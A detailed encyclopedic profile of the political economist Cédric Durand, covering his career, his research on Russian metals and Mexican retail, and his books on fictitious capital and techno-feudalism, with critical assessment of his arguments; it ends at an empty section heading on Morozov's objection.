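# Cédric Durand: career, main books and public positions

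## Training, university posts and intellectual circle

Cédric Durand (born 1975) is a French political economist at the University of Geneva. He writes about how capitalism has changed since the 1970s through the growth of finance, the spread of production across borders and, lately, the power of large digital firms. His two best-known books are *Le capital fictif* (2014), on finance as a claim on future production, and *Technoféodalisme* (2020), on digital platforms and rent. Some of the ideas in these books first appeared in his earlier research on Russian steelworks and Mexican supermarkets, which took him years.

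### Career

Durand graduated from Sciences Po Grenoble and took his doctorate in 2002 at the École des hautes études en sciences sociales (EHESS) in Paris. His thesis was an "institutionalist" analysis of how firms in the Russian metal industry coordinated between 1992 and 2001. Jacques Sapir, an economist of the Soviet Union and its successor states, supervised it. Sapir reported in *Économie des systèmes économiques ex-soviétiques en transition* (2003) that in 2001–2002 he was teaching the foundations of institutional economics alongside the post-Soviet transition, with Russia as the main case. His research group, the CEMI, also held seminars twice a year with Russian colleagues.

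In *Transformations of the Russian Metallurgical Branch (1991-2000)*, Durand (2003) listed his affiliations as the CEMI and the University of Paris 7, where he was an ATER, a temporary teaching and research post that French universities typically give to people who are finishing a doctorate or have just done so. He then became a postdoctoral researcher in the economics faculty of the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM), funded by the French and Mexican foreign ministries. *Externalities from foreign direct investment in the Mexican retailing sector* (Durand, 2007) resulted from that stay. He submitted the manuscript in April 2005 and was at Lyon 1 University by the time it appeared.

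ScholarLink's directory entry, *Dr. Cédric Durand*, gives these dates for his permanent posts: lecturer at Lyon 1 from 2006 to 2008, lecturer at Université Sorbonne Paris Nord (formerly Paris 13) from 2008 to 2020, and associate professor at Geneva since 2020. "Lecturer" here most likely translates *maître de conférences*, the permanent French post below full professor. The entry also lists visits to the University of Massachusetts Amherst (2015), the New School in New York (2017) and the University of Bergamo (2018).

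Sources differ on Durand's rank at the University of Geneva. Verso Books' *Cédric Durand*, his English publisher's author page, calls him "Professor of Political Economy". THE NEW INSTITUTE's *Cédric Durand*, a profile from a research institute that invited him for the winter term of 2025, also calls him a professor. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Cédric Durand* lists him as "associate professor". The University of Geneva's own *Department members* page confirms that he was an associate professor (*professeur associé*) in mid-2024, while colleagues such as Bruno Amable held full chairs (*professeur ordinaire*).

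Durand has kept ties with Paris Nord. An earlier version of his entry in RePEc, *Cédric Durand*, divided his affiliation equally between Geneva and the Centre d'économie de l'Université de Paris Nord (CEPN). Economists register their own affiliations in this bibliographic database. The CEPN promotes its methodological pluralism and its work on "the evolution of capitalisms", and Durand belonged to it before he taught at the university. EconPapers' *Details about Cédric Durand*, updated in December 2025, still lists Geneva but replaces the CEPN with another Paris Nord unit, on the analysis of crises and transitions.

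### The régulation school, Marx and rent

THE NEW INSTITUTE and INET both place Durand in two traditions, Marxism and the French *régulation* school. *Régulation* here means the way a system keeps itself going, as a thermostat keeps a room at a steady temperature. It does not mean the rules a government imposes on firms, which French calls *réglementation*.

The régulation school began in the 1970s, and its founding text is Michel Aglietta's 1976 book on the crises of American capitalism. Its members try to explain why capitalist economies have grown fairly steadily for decades before breaking down, even though firms compete, workers and employers fight over wages, and nobody is in charge of the whole. They look for the explanation in institutions: how wages are bargained, how firms compete, how money and credit work, what the state does, and on what terms the country trades. When these fit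 together, production and demand grow at compatible rates. The standard case is the boom after 1945. Assembly lines raised output per worker and collective agreements raised wages at roughly the same pace, so workers could buy the cars and refrigerators they made. When productivity growth slowed from the late 1960s, the arrangement could no longer sustain itself, and a long crisis followed.

Aglietta began from Marx, so the two traditions overlap a good deal. Marxist political economy adds questions about who produces the surplus, who takes it, and by what power. The surplus is the output left after firms have paid wages and replaced worn-out equipment. A régulationist can stop at describing a stable economy, but a Marxist will also ask at whose expense it is stable and expect the conflict to return.

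Much of Durand's early work concerns the passage between rent and predation, two ways of taking the surplus with no sharp line between them. Rent is income from controlling something others need, rather than from producing more. A landlord, for example, does not increase the harvest, but the farmer needs the landlord's permission to plant and pays for it. Predation is a rougher practice in which someone uses power over producers, or over the rules of exchange, to take value they have produced, and may leave them unable to go on producing.

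### The Russian metal industry

Durand's doctoral research shows the institutionalist side of this training more than the Marxist one. The 2003 article draws on theories of path dependence and transaction costs (the expense of finding, bargaining with and policing a trading partner), and its bibliography does not include Marx. It applies *régulation*, a concept built for whole national economies, to a single industry. Durand justifies this by the industry's autonomy from the rest of the Russian economy, an autonomy that came largely from exports.

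He did the fieldwork on several trips from 1997 onwards. He visited Moscow, St Petersburg, Lipetsk, which had one of Russia's three most important metal plants, and Samara, where an aluminium group had bought two factories. He interviewed managers, workers, trade unionists, economists and officials, and checked what they told him against the state statistics committee and the national, local and trade press. He counted tonnes instead of roubles where he could, because he did not trust Russian price data.

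By 1997, Russian output of ferrous metals (iron and steel) had fallen to 56.7 per cent of its 1990 level, and output of non-ferrous metals, here chiefly aluminium, to 55.7 per cent. Russian industrial output as a whole fell further, to 48.9 per cent. Output of ore, cast iron and raw aluminium held up much better than that of steel pipe and rolled aluminium, which need more processing, so Russian production shifted back towards less processed products.

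Durand was struck that plants stood idle while people and infrastructure still needed metal. He attributes this to a shortage of money. Inflation wiped out firms' savings at the start of the reforms, tight monetary policy then left them short of credit, and high interest on government bonds drew away what little finance there was. Managers fell back on barter and IOUs, as they had under Soviet planning. Barter works between partners who depend on each other, so a steelworks and its power supplier could keep trading, but weaker customers lacked that leverage. From 1997 the steel plants required cash from Russian buyers, sometimes in advance, and many buyers had none. The carmaker VAZ ended up buying Russian-made steel in the Netherlands.

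Foreign customers paid in money, so the metal industry turned to exports. The exported share of ferrous production rose from 3 per cent at the start of the 1990s to 65 per cent in 1997, and that of non-ferrous metals from about 20 to more than 80 per cent. Cast iron cost 58 per cent more inside Russia than abroad in 1997, and Durand blames the political choice to favour exports for part of the collapse in home demand. This inference is weaker than the rest of his argument, because sellers in a barter economy tend to raise their nominal prices to cover the trouble of being paid in kind. Some of the price gap may therefore reflect how Russians paid rather than what the metal was worth.

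Who gained from the exports? For much of the decade it was the traders, through an arrangement called tolling:

1. A trading company delivers the raw material, for instance alumina, to a smelter.
2. The smelter turns it into metal for a processing fee, and never owns the metal.
3. The trader sells the metal abroad and keeps the difference.

Smelters accepted poor terms because they had to run at high volume to cover their costs and their managers had no experience of foreign trade. Traders' margins sometimes exceeded 50 per cent. Durand speaks of predation and "middleman" rents because traders took the profit before the smelters could reinvest it.

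Control of the plants went through three phases. From 1992 to 1995, Trans World Group, a nominally British company under the Tchernoj brothers, dominated. It held only about 15 per cent of the shares in most enterprises, but President Yeltsin's support also gave it effective control of the state's 30 per cent or so. Workers held about half, but their shares were too dispersed to give them influence. In 1995 Trans World's patrons lost influence in the Kremlin. Meanwhile, the "loans-for-shares" scheme, in which the government pledged company shares to banks in return for credit, brought Moscow banks into the leading firms, where they mostly sided with the managers against Trans World. The financial crisis of 1998 then ruined the banks. Plant managers increased their holdings, and the energy companies Gazprom and Sibneft entered the industry. By 2000 one group, Russkij Aliuminij, produced about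 70 per cent of the country's aluminium. Many of the managers in charge at the end had once belonged to Trans World Group, so the turnover at the top was only partial.

Durand dates the change of regime to 1998. The devaluation of the rouble raised exporters' earnings and brought cash back into everyday transactions. The government withdrew the tax advantages of tolling, so profits began to stay inside the companies. Owners who expected to keep their plants had less reason to strip them. In Lipetsk, managers and employees of the steelworks dominated the town council, and the plant's director, Vladimir Lisin, was a leading politician in the region. Durand calls the result "corporatist stabilization", and he did not think it would do Russia much good. The new owners relied on Soviet-built equipment, cheap inputs and export sales, and innovated little. Most of the burden had fallen on workers,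 whose real wages almost halved between 1991 and 1995. Ferrous metallurgy shed about a fifth of its employees between 1993 and 1999. A year later, in *De la prédation à la rente, émergence et stabilisation d'une oligarchie capitaliste* ("From predation to rent, emergence and stabilisation of a capitalist oligarchy"), Durand (2004) extended the account to 2002. He traces the oligarchy's origins to the predatory behaviour that the privatisations and the abrupt opening of trade had allowed, and describes the outcome as a rent-based export model.

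A study of one industry lets the reader follow a tonne of aluminium from the trader's alumina to the trader's bank account and see where the money leaves, which no national average would show. Such a study is much weaker at identifying causes. The reforms that Durand blames coincided with the break-up of the Soviet Union and the collapse of military orders, and there is no way to tell how much each contributed without a comparison, such as Polish steel or a Russian industry that had nothing to export. Smelters were also unusual because they could sell abroad, while most machine builders could not. It is therefore a stretch for Durand to present the industry as a typical example of how economic power became concentrated in Russia.

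Two further weaknesses have to do with measurement. Durand never separates rent from the ordinary advantage of a low-cost producer, and the same cheap power and paid-off furnaces could count as either. And one striking figure, that capital flight from Russia in 1996 was ten times total investment in the economy, rests on a statement by a Duma member at a Paris conference. Taken literally it cannot be right. Russia was investing something like a fifth of its national income at the time, so the flight would have come to about twice that income. (As a multiple of *foreign* investment the number would be plausible.)

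The break at 1998 also rested on only a few years of evidence, but Durand has stood by it. *Après la paix froide. Retour sur la trajectoire du capitalisme russe*, his later essay for the journal *Contretemps*, still treats 1991–1998 as a distinct period. The order that followed was less stable than "stabilization" implies. In 2007 and 2008 he was publishing on the state's return to production in Russia, according to EconPapers. *Too big, too quick*, written with Marc Lautier in 2013, examines the metal companies' expansion abroad against the background of a rapid rise in Russian foreign investment in the 2000s and a "spectacular retreat" from 2008.

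### From Russian metal to Mexican retail

Durand then studied supermarkets in Mexico, again asking who gains when a market opens. Wal-Mart had bought a majority of Cifra, the country's main retailer, in 1997. Using official statistics, company reports and interviews, Durand found that foreign investment sped up the modernisation of the trade, but that the gains went mostly to Wal-Mart. Its real earnings rose by about 30 per cent between 1995 and 2003, while those of Gigante and Comercial Mexicana fell sharply. Real pay in self-service stores dropped by 18 per cent between 1994 and 2003. Imports rose from 20 per cent of Wal-Mart's purchases in 1997 to more than 55 per cent in 2002, and local suppliers had to wait 120 days for payment. Durand deliberately left out consumer prices, taking it as accepted that they fall, and this omission matters for the overall verdict. In later work on foreign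 retailers in Mexico, Atkin and Faber confirm the harm to domestic stores' profits and to the incomes of traditional retail workers, but find that every income group gained on average, the better-off most. Iacovone and Javorcik also take a more favourable view of the effect on suppliers. Their model predicts a higher rate of innovation, and data on Mexican producers from 1994 to 2002 support it. Durand and Wrigley (2009) then compared Wal-Mart with Carrefour in *Institutional and Economic Determinants of Transnational Retailer Expansion and Performance*. They argued that the same retailer does well in one country and badly in another because of when and how it entered, its power over suppliers, and its sensitivity to local labour organisation and standards.

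### Journals, co-authors and politics

Durand publishes academic articles in journals such as the *Cambridge Journal of Economics* and *World Development*. He writes political essays for *Contretemps*, a radical French online journal, and for the London-based *New Left Review* and its blog *Sidecar*. Verso Books lists him as a regular contributor to all three.

His closest collaborator on political work is the sociologist Razmig Keucheyan. Their 2015 paper "Bureaucratic Caesarism" analyses the European crisis using the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci's idea of Caesarism, a situation in which opposing social forces are deadlocked and a third power steps in above them. They turned to economic planning in 2019 and have worked on it since. Durand writes his more technical papers with others, including William Milberg of the New School and Cecilia Rikap, with whom he works on large firms' control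 of knowledge.

The books he has edited follow the same two lines. *En finir avec l'Europe* (2013), roughly "Having done with Europe", is part of the French left's debate after the euro crisis over whether the European Union can be reformed. *Penser la monnaie et la finance avec Marx* (2018) is a scholarly tribute to Suzanne de Brunhoff, a French Marxist economist of money. Durand edited it with Daniel Cohen, Riccardo Bellofiore of Bergamo and André Orléan, a leading régulationist.

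In 2011 Durand was also a member of the New Anticapitalist Party (NPA), which grew out of the Trotskyist left in 2009 and kept its distance from possible allies. That February he and Keucheyan published an article in the daily *Libération*, "L'isolement du NPA" ("The isolation of the NPA"), urging their party to engage constructively with the other currents of the radical left. By 2023 Durand held the economics chair at the Institut La Boétie, the think tank close to La France insoumise, the largest of those currents.

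## Fictitious Capital: finance as a claim on future production

Durand wrote *Le capital fictif* (2014) in response to the financial crisis of 2007–2008 and the long slump that followed. Verso published an English translation, *Fictitious Capital* (2017), with figures running to 2014 or 2015. Durand grants that fraud was common on Wall Street, but he spends the first chapter arguing that the immorality of bankers does not explain the crisis. (The trade magazine Publishers Weekly, reviewing *Fictitious Capital*, nonetheless told its readers that the book investigates the "terrifying, amoral nature of finance".)

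Durand asks why finance grew so large while the rich economies grew so slowly. The historian Fernand Braudel called the rise of finance a "sign of autumn", because the merchants of Venice, Genoa and Amsterdam withdrew from trade to live off their investments as their cities passed their peak. Durand thinks the rich countries have reached the same stage. He admits that this needs proof, since finance can also support an economy's rise, as it did when banks funded Germany's industrial take-off.

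### What is fictitious about it

Fictitious capital is Marx's term for tradable legal claims on income that nobody has produced yet. A share in a steelworks has a price, and so does the steelworks itself, but there is only one steelworks. A government bond has no such asset behind it, only the taxes that the state expects to collect.

The price of such a claim is K = R/i, where R is the income it pays each year and i is the interest rate. For example, a claim that pays 5 euros a year forever is worth 100 euros at an interest rate of 5 per cent, because lending 100 euros at that rate would also bring in 5 euros a year. If the rate falls to 2.5 per cent, the claim's value doubles to 200 euros. Its owner can then borrow twice as much against it, though it still pays 5 euros a year and nobody has produced anything more.

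Marx counted three forms of fictitious capital: the money banks create when they lend more than savers have deposited, government bonds, and shares. The Earl of Liverpool had already used the phrase in 1805 to warn George III about paper money. Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian free-market economist, later developed the same worry into a theory of crises. He argued that if credit exceeds saving, firms start more projects than the available resources can complete, and a crash must follow. Durand sides with Marx, who thought that lending beyond savings sometimes succeeds and then speeds up growth.

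### Pre-validation and pseudo-validation

Suppose a bank lends to a shoe manufacturer, which pays wages and buys leather before it has sold any shoes. Durand calls this pre-validation. By lending, the bank treats the work as useful before any customer has confirmed that it is. If the shoes sell, the firm repays the bank, and credit has helped to make something that would not otherwise exist. If they don't, somebody has to take the loss.

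In the 1970s, the Marxist monetary economist Suzanne de Brunhoff identified a third possibility, which she called pseudo-validation. Prices rise, the shoes sell for more, and the firm repays the loan in full. Everyone believes the bet has succeeded, but the money has lost value. In an interview for the news site Mediapart, *Le camp progressiste doit se préparer à la prochaine crise financière* (2018), Durand argued that financial markets now do what inflation did then. New securities replace old ones, some large firms borrow to pay dividends, and low interest rates keep asset prices up. The claims add up to more than production can ever pay, but nobody notices until many of their owners want to buy goods instead of other claims.

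Central banks can delay that moment by buying bonds, which pushes interest rates down. In the formula, a lower i means a higher K. Governments help by rescuing banks and letting lenders expect further rescues. Durand calls the income that finance draws from the state in these ways "political profits", and includes interest on the public debt. He cites an estimate that the expectation of rescue was worth 233 billion euros to Europe's big banks in 2012, or 1.8 per cent of European GDP. He concedes that such calculations are precarious, but concludes from them that the banks would have made considerable losses without that expectation.

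Durand's main example of who pays for this is Greece, where European governments put creditors' claims ahead of wages, pensions and public services. He therefore denies that "financial stability" is a public good from which everyone benefits. This goes too far, because a collapse of the payments system would hurt wage-earners too, and Durand himself accepts that the rescues of 2008 helped indirectly to stop unemployment rising. His claim that the gains were uneven is better supported. In the United States, the incomes of the richest 1 per cent rose by 31.4 per cent between 2009 and 2012, against 0.4 per cent for everyone else. That comparison makes his case look somewhat stronger than it is, because it starts just after top incomes had slumped.

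Durand explains cause and effect most clearly in the same interview, where he calls financialisation "un symptôme" of capitalism's loss of vigour that postpones the system's contradictions without resolving them. Following the German sociologist Wolfgang Streeck, he says rich countries bought time with inflation in the 1970s, then with public debt, then with private debt, and finally with their central banks.

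### Measuring the claims

To measure fictitious capital, Durand adds up three things: credit to households and non-financial firms, government debt, and the stock-market value of listed companies. He does this for the United States, Japan, Germany, France, Britain, Canada, Italy, the Netherlands, South Korea, Australia and Spain. These are the averages for the eleven countries, as a share of GDP:

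| Component | Earlier level | Later level |
|---|---|---|
| Private credit | 72% (1970s) | 174% (2007) |
| Government debt | about 30% (mid-1970s) | 100% (2015) |
| Stock-market value | 24% (1979) | 85% (2015) |
| All three together | 151% (1979) | 358% (2014) |

The total fell in each crisis but soon began rising again. After 2008, private credit levelled off and public debt grew in its place. Japan's total reached 407 per cent at the height of its bubble in the late 1980s, fell for a decade, and stood at 485 per cent in 2014. Durand leaves derivatives out of the total because the categories overlap. The face value of privately negotiated derivatives rose from three times world GDP in 1998 to more than ten times in 2007, then fell to 6.7 times by 2015.

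These figures show that the stock of claims has grown much faster than output, but not that the claims take a growing share of output each year, which is what the book's subtitle, *How Finance Is Appropriating Our Future*, suggests. To use invented rates again, claims worth 150 per cent of GDP that yield 6 per cent cost the economy 9 per cent of GDP a year, the same as claims worth 360 per cent that yield 2.5 per cent. Durand's own data on households show a similar pattern in the early 2000s, when British and American families borrowed heavily but falling interest rates kept their interest payments roughly stable as a share of income.

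*Financial accumulation in the rich countries since 1970* (2015), a four-page policy brief, avoids the difficulty by measuring flows. In it Durand follows the American sociologist Greta Krippner, who defined financialisation as a shift of profit-making towards finance. The brief covers the five largest rich economies and uses three indicators: the size of the financial sector, its share of all profits, and the financial income of non-financial firms. In the book, Durand applies the same indicators and gets less uniform results. Finance, insurance and real estate together grew by about half relative to GDP between 1980 and 2014. When he excludes real estate, he finds no general increase in France, Germany or Japan since the 1990s.

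### High profits and weak investment

Profit rates in rich countries stopped falling in the early 1980s. Firms with healthy profits usually invest, but investment kept falling as a share of GDP. Durand calls this puzzle "profits without accumulation" and considers three explanations.

The first explanation is that shareholders and creditors drain firms of the money they would have invested. French non-financial firms paid out interest and dividends worth about 40 per cent of their gross operating profits in the early 1970s and over 110 per cent in 2008. They could pay out more than they earned from their operations because they also received dividends, and their financial income rose from 8 to 88 per cent of operating profits. Once Durand subtracts what firms receive from what they pay, the growing drain disappears everywhere except perhaps in the United States. This result, the most useful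 in the book, counts against a view that many of his allies on the left hold.

The second explanation is that managers lost interest in investing. Shareholders now expect a minimum return, so boards reject projects that would earn less, and financial assets are easier to sell than factories. Durand accepts part of this, but good investments also raise share prices, so shareholders' greed alone cannot explain why managers avoid them. It also does not explain why investment failed to recover after profits did.

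He puts most weight on the third explanation, globalisation. A firm that earns its profits through suppliers in Bangladesh or subsidiaries in China can increase its domestic profits without building a new factory at home. With Céline Baud he had studied the world's ten largest retailers. Between 1992 and 2007 these retailers cut their stocks from 49 to 34 days' worth of sales, while their debts, mostly to suppliers, grew from about 30 days' worth to 43. By 2007 suppliers were in effect lending the retailers more than the value of their stock.

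The retail study documents the mechanism well, but the evidence for whole economies is weaker. Since 1990, investment has risen in poorer countries as it fell in rich ones, and Durand suggests that the investment in poorer countries has replaced investment in rich ones. Yet most foreign investment by rich-country firms goes to other rich countries, and China paid for its boom mainly with domestic savings.

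The titles that EconPapers lists show how he developed the argument. Two working papers from 2016 examine the link between investment and profit under "financialisation and globalisation". The version that Durand and Maxime Gueuder published in the *Review of Political Economy* in 2018 adds a third cause, "monopolisation". He explained the mechanism in the Mediapart interview that summer. A dominant firm can keep its prices high and its suppliers cheap. Competitors don't force it to invest, and no new project pays as well as its existing business, so it hoards cash or hands it to shareholders. This supplies what the second explanation lacked, a reason for investment to stay low after profits have recovered. (How control of knowledge and data produces such positions is a subject of his later work on digital firms.)

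All this makes it harder to call finance a mere symptom. If shareholders' demands lead boards to turn down projects, finance is also one of the causes of slow growth. Durand makes this point in the book's last chapter, and the 2018 formula is too simple.

### The dispute with Harribey

The most searching criticism came from another Marxist, the economist Jean-Marie Harribey. In *La baudruche du capital fictif* (2015), he accepts that shares and derivatives are fictitious capital but rejects Durand's other two categories, bank-created money and public debt. He argues that money created by a bank is purchasing power as soon as it circulates, and is not fictitious once a firm has spent it on machines. Public debt, too, often pays for real assets such as roads and schools. In his view, claims become fictitious only when markets value them above what labour can produce. He also objects to Durand's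 statement that growing fictitious capital means growing "validated" value, because a claim cannot be both fictitious and validated.

His other objection is that the book blurs the source of financial profit when it describes interest on household or government debt as a separate kind of gain. He argues that all financial profit ultimately comes from productive labour. French households paid 23.1 billion euros in interest in 2013 and received 34.3 billion, so some households were transferring income to others, and finance was not exploiting households as a group.

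Durand's reply, *Sur le capital fictif* (2015), appeared the same day. He argues that new money brings no new resources. It may put idle workers and unsold goods to use, or it may go into assets that exist only in speculators' fantasies, and the concept of fictitious capital has to cover both outcomes. Government bonds work as capital for their owners, who pledge them as collateral for further loans, although the interest comes from taxes rather than from a state-run business. Durand agrees that finance creates no value, but he wants to keep the separate categories because an underpaid worker, an indebted family and a taxpayer face different opponents. He does not answer the point about household interest. François Chesnais, whose work on finance Durand had drawn on, largely sided with Harribey in *Capital fictif, dictature des actionnaires et des créanciers* (2015), and found the place of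 value theory in Durand's book "très flou" (very hazy).

Anyone can measure fictitious capital under Durand's broad definition, whereas Harribey's requires knowing what assets are really worth, which usually becomes clear only after a crash. But Durand's total includes both sound and hopeless mortgages, so we cannot infer from its growth alone that a crisis is near.

### The 2018 warning and the return of inflation

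In June 2017 American share prices were buoyant and the Federal Reserve had announced a series of interest rate rises. Durand wrote in *Farewell to Financial Hegemony* (2017) that finance was calm "on the surface". In the Mediapart interview a year later, he said he did not think the financial "baudruche" (a balloon, or windbag) could hold for very long without central bank support and expanding world trade.

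Events over the next two years fit his argument fairly well. American share prices fell by almost a fifth in late 2018, and the Federal Reserve stopped raising rates and then cut them. When the pandemic struck in March 2020, the Fed bought far more assets than it had in response to the 2008 crisis, and markets recovered within months. Nobody can say how far they would have fallen without this intervention, but the Fed was evidently unwilling to risk a deeper fall.

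The harder test came in 2022, when the Federal Reserve began raising its rate to fight inflation. It raised the rate from near zero to more than 5 per cent in about sixteen months and sold down its holdings. Shares fell by about a quarter, but by January 2024 they had passed their old record. Central banks did provide some support. The Bank of England bought government bonds in the autumn of 2022 to stop a spiral of forced selling by pension funds, and the Federal Reserve lent freely to banks after Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, but there was no general collapse. Taken at face value, Durand's warning was wrong, or at least he underestimated how well large firms' profits would hold up without cheap money.

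A less noticed remark in the same interview has held up better. Durand said central bank money had raised the price of assets rather than goods because it went to people who saved it, and that inflation would eventually return if the money went directly to workers on modest pay. In 2020 and 2021, governments sent households large sums, central banks bought much of the debt, and inflation returned. Supply chain disruptions and expensive energy also raised prices, so this only partly confirms his prediction.

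Durand's later account allows for both real and monetary causes of inflation. EconPapers lists a 2023 article, "L'inflation comme phénomène réel et monétaire" ("Inflation as a real and monetary phenomenon"), whose title contradicts Milton Friedman's dictum that inflation is always and everywhere monetary. In a 2022 essay for *New Left Review*, "The End of Financial Hegemony?", he described how rising prices had put central banks in a bind, since higher rates threaten the assets they had spent a decade protecting, while inflation reduces the real value of what creditors are owed. This loss to creditors is de Brunhoff's pseudo-validation in its original form, in which debtors repay in full but in money that buys less.

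## Techno-feudalism: digital platforms and rent

Durand's explanation of weak investment left open what stops rivals from undercutting large firms that keep their profits high without building much. In *Intellectual monopoly in global value chains* (2019, in print 2020), Durand and Milberg argue that control over knowledge stops them. The article deals with goods such as phones and trainers that firms in several countries make together, usually under a lead firm. The lead firm may own no factories, but it owns intangibles, which are assets without physical substance such as software, designs, brands and know-how. Following the economist Ugo Pagano, Durand and Milberg call lasting control over such knowledge "intellectual monopoly".

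### Four rents from knowledge

Patents, copyrights and trademarks bring in *legal rents*. A drug company with a patent can charge many times what a pill costs to make, because the law bars anyone else from making it.

*Vertical natural monopoly rents* go to the firm that coordinates the supply chain. Chips, glass, assembly and shops are worth more in combination than apart, but combining them requires information systems that are expensive to build and of little use elsewhere, so a second firm rarely finds it worthwhile to build its own. Apple gave up its factories in Colorado and California and built up control over nearly every step from design to shop. When it asks a supplier for a price, it also demands the supplier's estimates of materials, labour and profit, which leaves the supplier little to bargain with.

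*Intangibles-differential rents* arise because a design costs the same however many products are sold, while the cost of factory work rises with each one made. Suppose a brand spends 50 million euros on designing and advertising a shoe that costs 20 euros to sew. If sales grow from 5 million pairs to 10 million, design and advertising fall from 10 euros a pair to 5, while sewing still costs about 20. The brand gains most of the benefit from growth, provided that competitors do not force it to cut the price. This rent therefore depends on the legal rent, since without the trademark anyone could sell the same shoe.

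*Data-driven innovation rents* go to the firm that collects everyone else's information. Walmart, for example, lets each of its more than 17,500 suppliers see the sales of that supplier's own products, while Walmart sees the sales of all of them. It also sees much about how suppliers plan production, and can use all this information to improve its own business.

Meanwhile, suppliers compete for the lead firm's orders. Stan Shih, the founder of the Taiwanese computer maker Acer, drew the result as a "smile curve", in which value added is high in design and marketing, at the two ends, and low in assembly, in the middle. Competition among factories lowers the middle further, and Durand and Milberg add that intellectual monopoly raises the ends.

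In 2016 rich countries received 323 billion dollars in international payments for intellectual property, while low- and middle-income countries received 3 billion. The gap partly reflects where companies book their income for tax purposes. Durand and Milberg report, for example, that Apple moved intellectual property rights to Ireland. They also acknowledge that lead firms seldom control a whole chain, and that Foxconn in electronics and Bosch in car parts have gained power of their own. They make a good case that the four mechanisms exist, but they do not measure how much profit each one yields or how much of that profit only repays the cost of research.

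### From monopoly to techno-feudalism

In *Technoféodalisme* (2020), Durand bases a theory of the whole digital economy on these rents. He takes the term from the manual of a 1990 role-playing game, in which giant firms offer workers protection in a chaotic world and demand loyalty in return. The University of Geneva's repository dates David Broder's English translation, *How Silicon Valley Unleashed Techno-Feudalism*, to 3 September 2024, and Verso also lists a 2025 paperback.

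The book opens with an attack on the "Silicon Valley consensus", the belief that start-ups and digital technology would bring competition, freer work and faster growth. Durand grants that new firms displaced old ones at an unusual rate from the late 1970s to about 2000. He attributes this to temporary causes, including the adoption of a new technology, rivals from Europe and Asia, and deregulation. Since then the number of listed American companies has halved. He cites an IMF study which found that firms' mark-ups in advanced economies rose by 39 per cent between 1980 and 2016, mostly after 2000. Higher mark-ups can reflect the cost of writing software that is nearly free to copy, but the study found that profitability rose too, which supports Durand's reading. Successful start-ups either grow into large firms or sell themselves to one, as YouTube did to Google in 2006.

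The promise of freer work has not been kept either. In Amazon's warehouses, a synthetic voice tells workers through a headset which parcel to pick up, and they confirm each one aloud. Amazon uses their answers to assess them and award bonuses. Productivity has also stagnated as digital technology has spread, despite the promise of growth.

Durand explains why competition doesn't come back in the digital economy by comparing data with land and industry. A new oil producer usually faces higher costs than the old ones, because they took the best fields. Extracting a barrel costs about 4 dollars in Saudi Arabia and 40 in the tar sands of Alberta. A new car factory, however, can be cheaper to run than an old one, so entrants have a chance. Digital entrants are in the same position as the new oil producer, since the best places to collect data are already occupied, and the incumbents enjoy economies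 of scale that no oil company has. Incumbents also get more out of each new source of data, because they can combine it with what they already hold. Siri, a voice assistant that grew out of research funded by the American military, was worth more within Apple's range of products than as a separate start-up.

Users make the service better by using it, and the better service attracts more users. Durand likens the result to the glebe, the soil to which a serf was bound. A consumer can live without the big platforms but faces some social isolation, and he compares this to the peasant who fled the lord's estate for a lonely plot at the edge of the known world. He calls the constraint on firms "absolue" (absolute), which is too strong, since he then admits that a firm can sometimes change provider at a high cost. Needing digital services in general is much like needing electricity, and a business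 pays a rent only if it is stuck with a particular supplier.

Predation has been a theme of Durand's work since his research on Russia. He now draws on the American economist Thorstein Veblen, who saw businessmen as more interested in obstructing industry than in running it, and on Mehrdad Vahabi, a contemporary economist who studies predation. Predation in this sense requires domination, so a mafia boss is a predator but a pickpocket is not. Durand still thinks that labour produces the surplus, and he rejects the view that information is becoming the main source of value. In his account, platforms take a growing share of the surplus that others produce, and they invest in order to take more. At best, their gains are offset by losses elsewhere in the economy, and at worst, the struggle over the surplus destroys wealth.

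Durand calls the shift to techno-feudalism a hypothesis, though his conclusion often treats it as under way. In its summary of the 2025 paperback, Verso states without qualification that capital "has abandoned production".

### Which parts of feudalism return

Durand drew the comparison most exactly in *Scouting capital's frontiers* (2022), his reply to a critic in *New Left Review*. He starts from the French medievalist Guy Bois, who defined feudalism as small individual production plus a levy that lords took by political force. Only the levy returns, he writes, and even that likeness to medieval Europe and Japan is "distant and incomplete". Together with the book, this gives the following picture:

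| Feature of feudalism | In the digital economy, according to Durand |
|---|---|
| Lords took a levy without organising the work | Returns: platforms charge for access, much like a road toll |
| Peasants could leave only at great risk | Returns in a milder form: leaving costs users contacts, data or customers |
| Power over land was also power over people | Returns: whoever owns the platform also steers behaviour on it |
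| Lords had little reason to raise productivity | Gains ground: firms invest in control at the expense of production |
| Peasants worked individually, with their own tools | Does not return: people depend on each other's work more than ever |
| Labour was unfree | Does not return: firms still hire wage workers, whose labour yields the surplus |

Durand's feudal analogy is weakest on force, because Google cannot send armed men to collect what it is owed, as a medieval lord could. Durand points instead to the difficulty of leaving platforms and to political support for monopolies, but under capitalism it is often hard to switch providers, as with mortgages. The feudal levy is a better analogy for an app store's commission, which a developer must pay to reach customers, than for a search engine that people use free of charge.

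### Carrefour, Amazon and Walmart

Durand tested part of the argument on retail, an industry he had followed since his postdoctoral work in Mexico. *Making profits by leading retailers in the digital transition*, a 2021 working paper by Baud and Durand, compares Carrefour, Amazon and Walmart from 1996 to 2019. The published version, *Profit-making, costs, and investments in the digitalization of retailing* (Durand and Baud, 2023), starts the comparison in 1995. They examined each company's financial record alongside its use of digital technology. The method is comparative history based on company accounts, without a statistical test of cause.

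In *Scouting capital's frontiers*, Durand cites the working paper's findings that Walmart's turn to digital technology kept it profitable while it invested less, and that Amazon opened its services to outside sellers to spread its fixed costs over more sales. He argues that in both cases, control over coordination produces income that tends to replace profit from making and selling things.

Walmart's annual reports confirm that its capital spending fell, from 15.7 billion dollars (about 4.5 per cent of sales) in the year to January 2007 to 10.7 billion (about 2 per cent) in the year to January 2020. This fits the book's argument well, but spending could also have fallen because Walmart had already covered the United States with stores and had fewer left to build.

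Amazon fits Durand's theory less easily. It spent 16.9 billion dollars on property and equipment in 2019, about 6 per cent of sales, or three times Walmart's rate. Cloud computing brought in an eighth of its sales and nearly two thirds of its operating profit. Outside sellers and cloud customers may well be captive, as Durand says, but Amazon had to build warehouses and data centres to capture them. Carrefour withdrew from one foreign market after another, including China in 2019. Durand's theory allows for losers, since only a few firms can occupy the centre of a network, but Durand and Baud attribute the firms' unequal development to managers' strategies as well as to technology. The study supports the claim that digital coordination changes how retailers earn money, but gives much less support to the claim that they are turning away from production.

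### Morozov's objection

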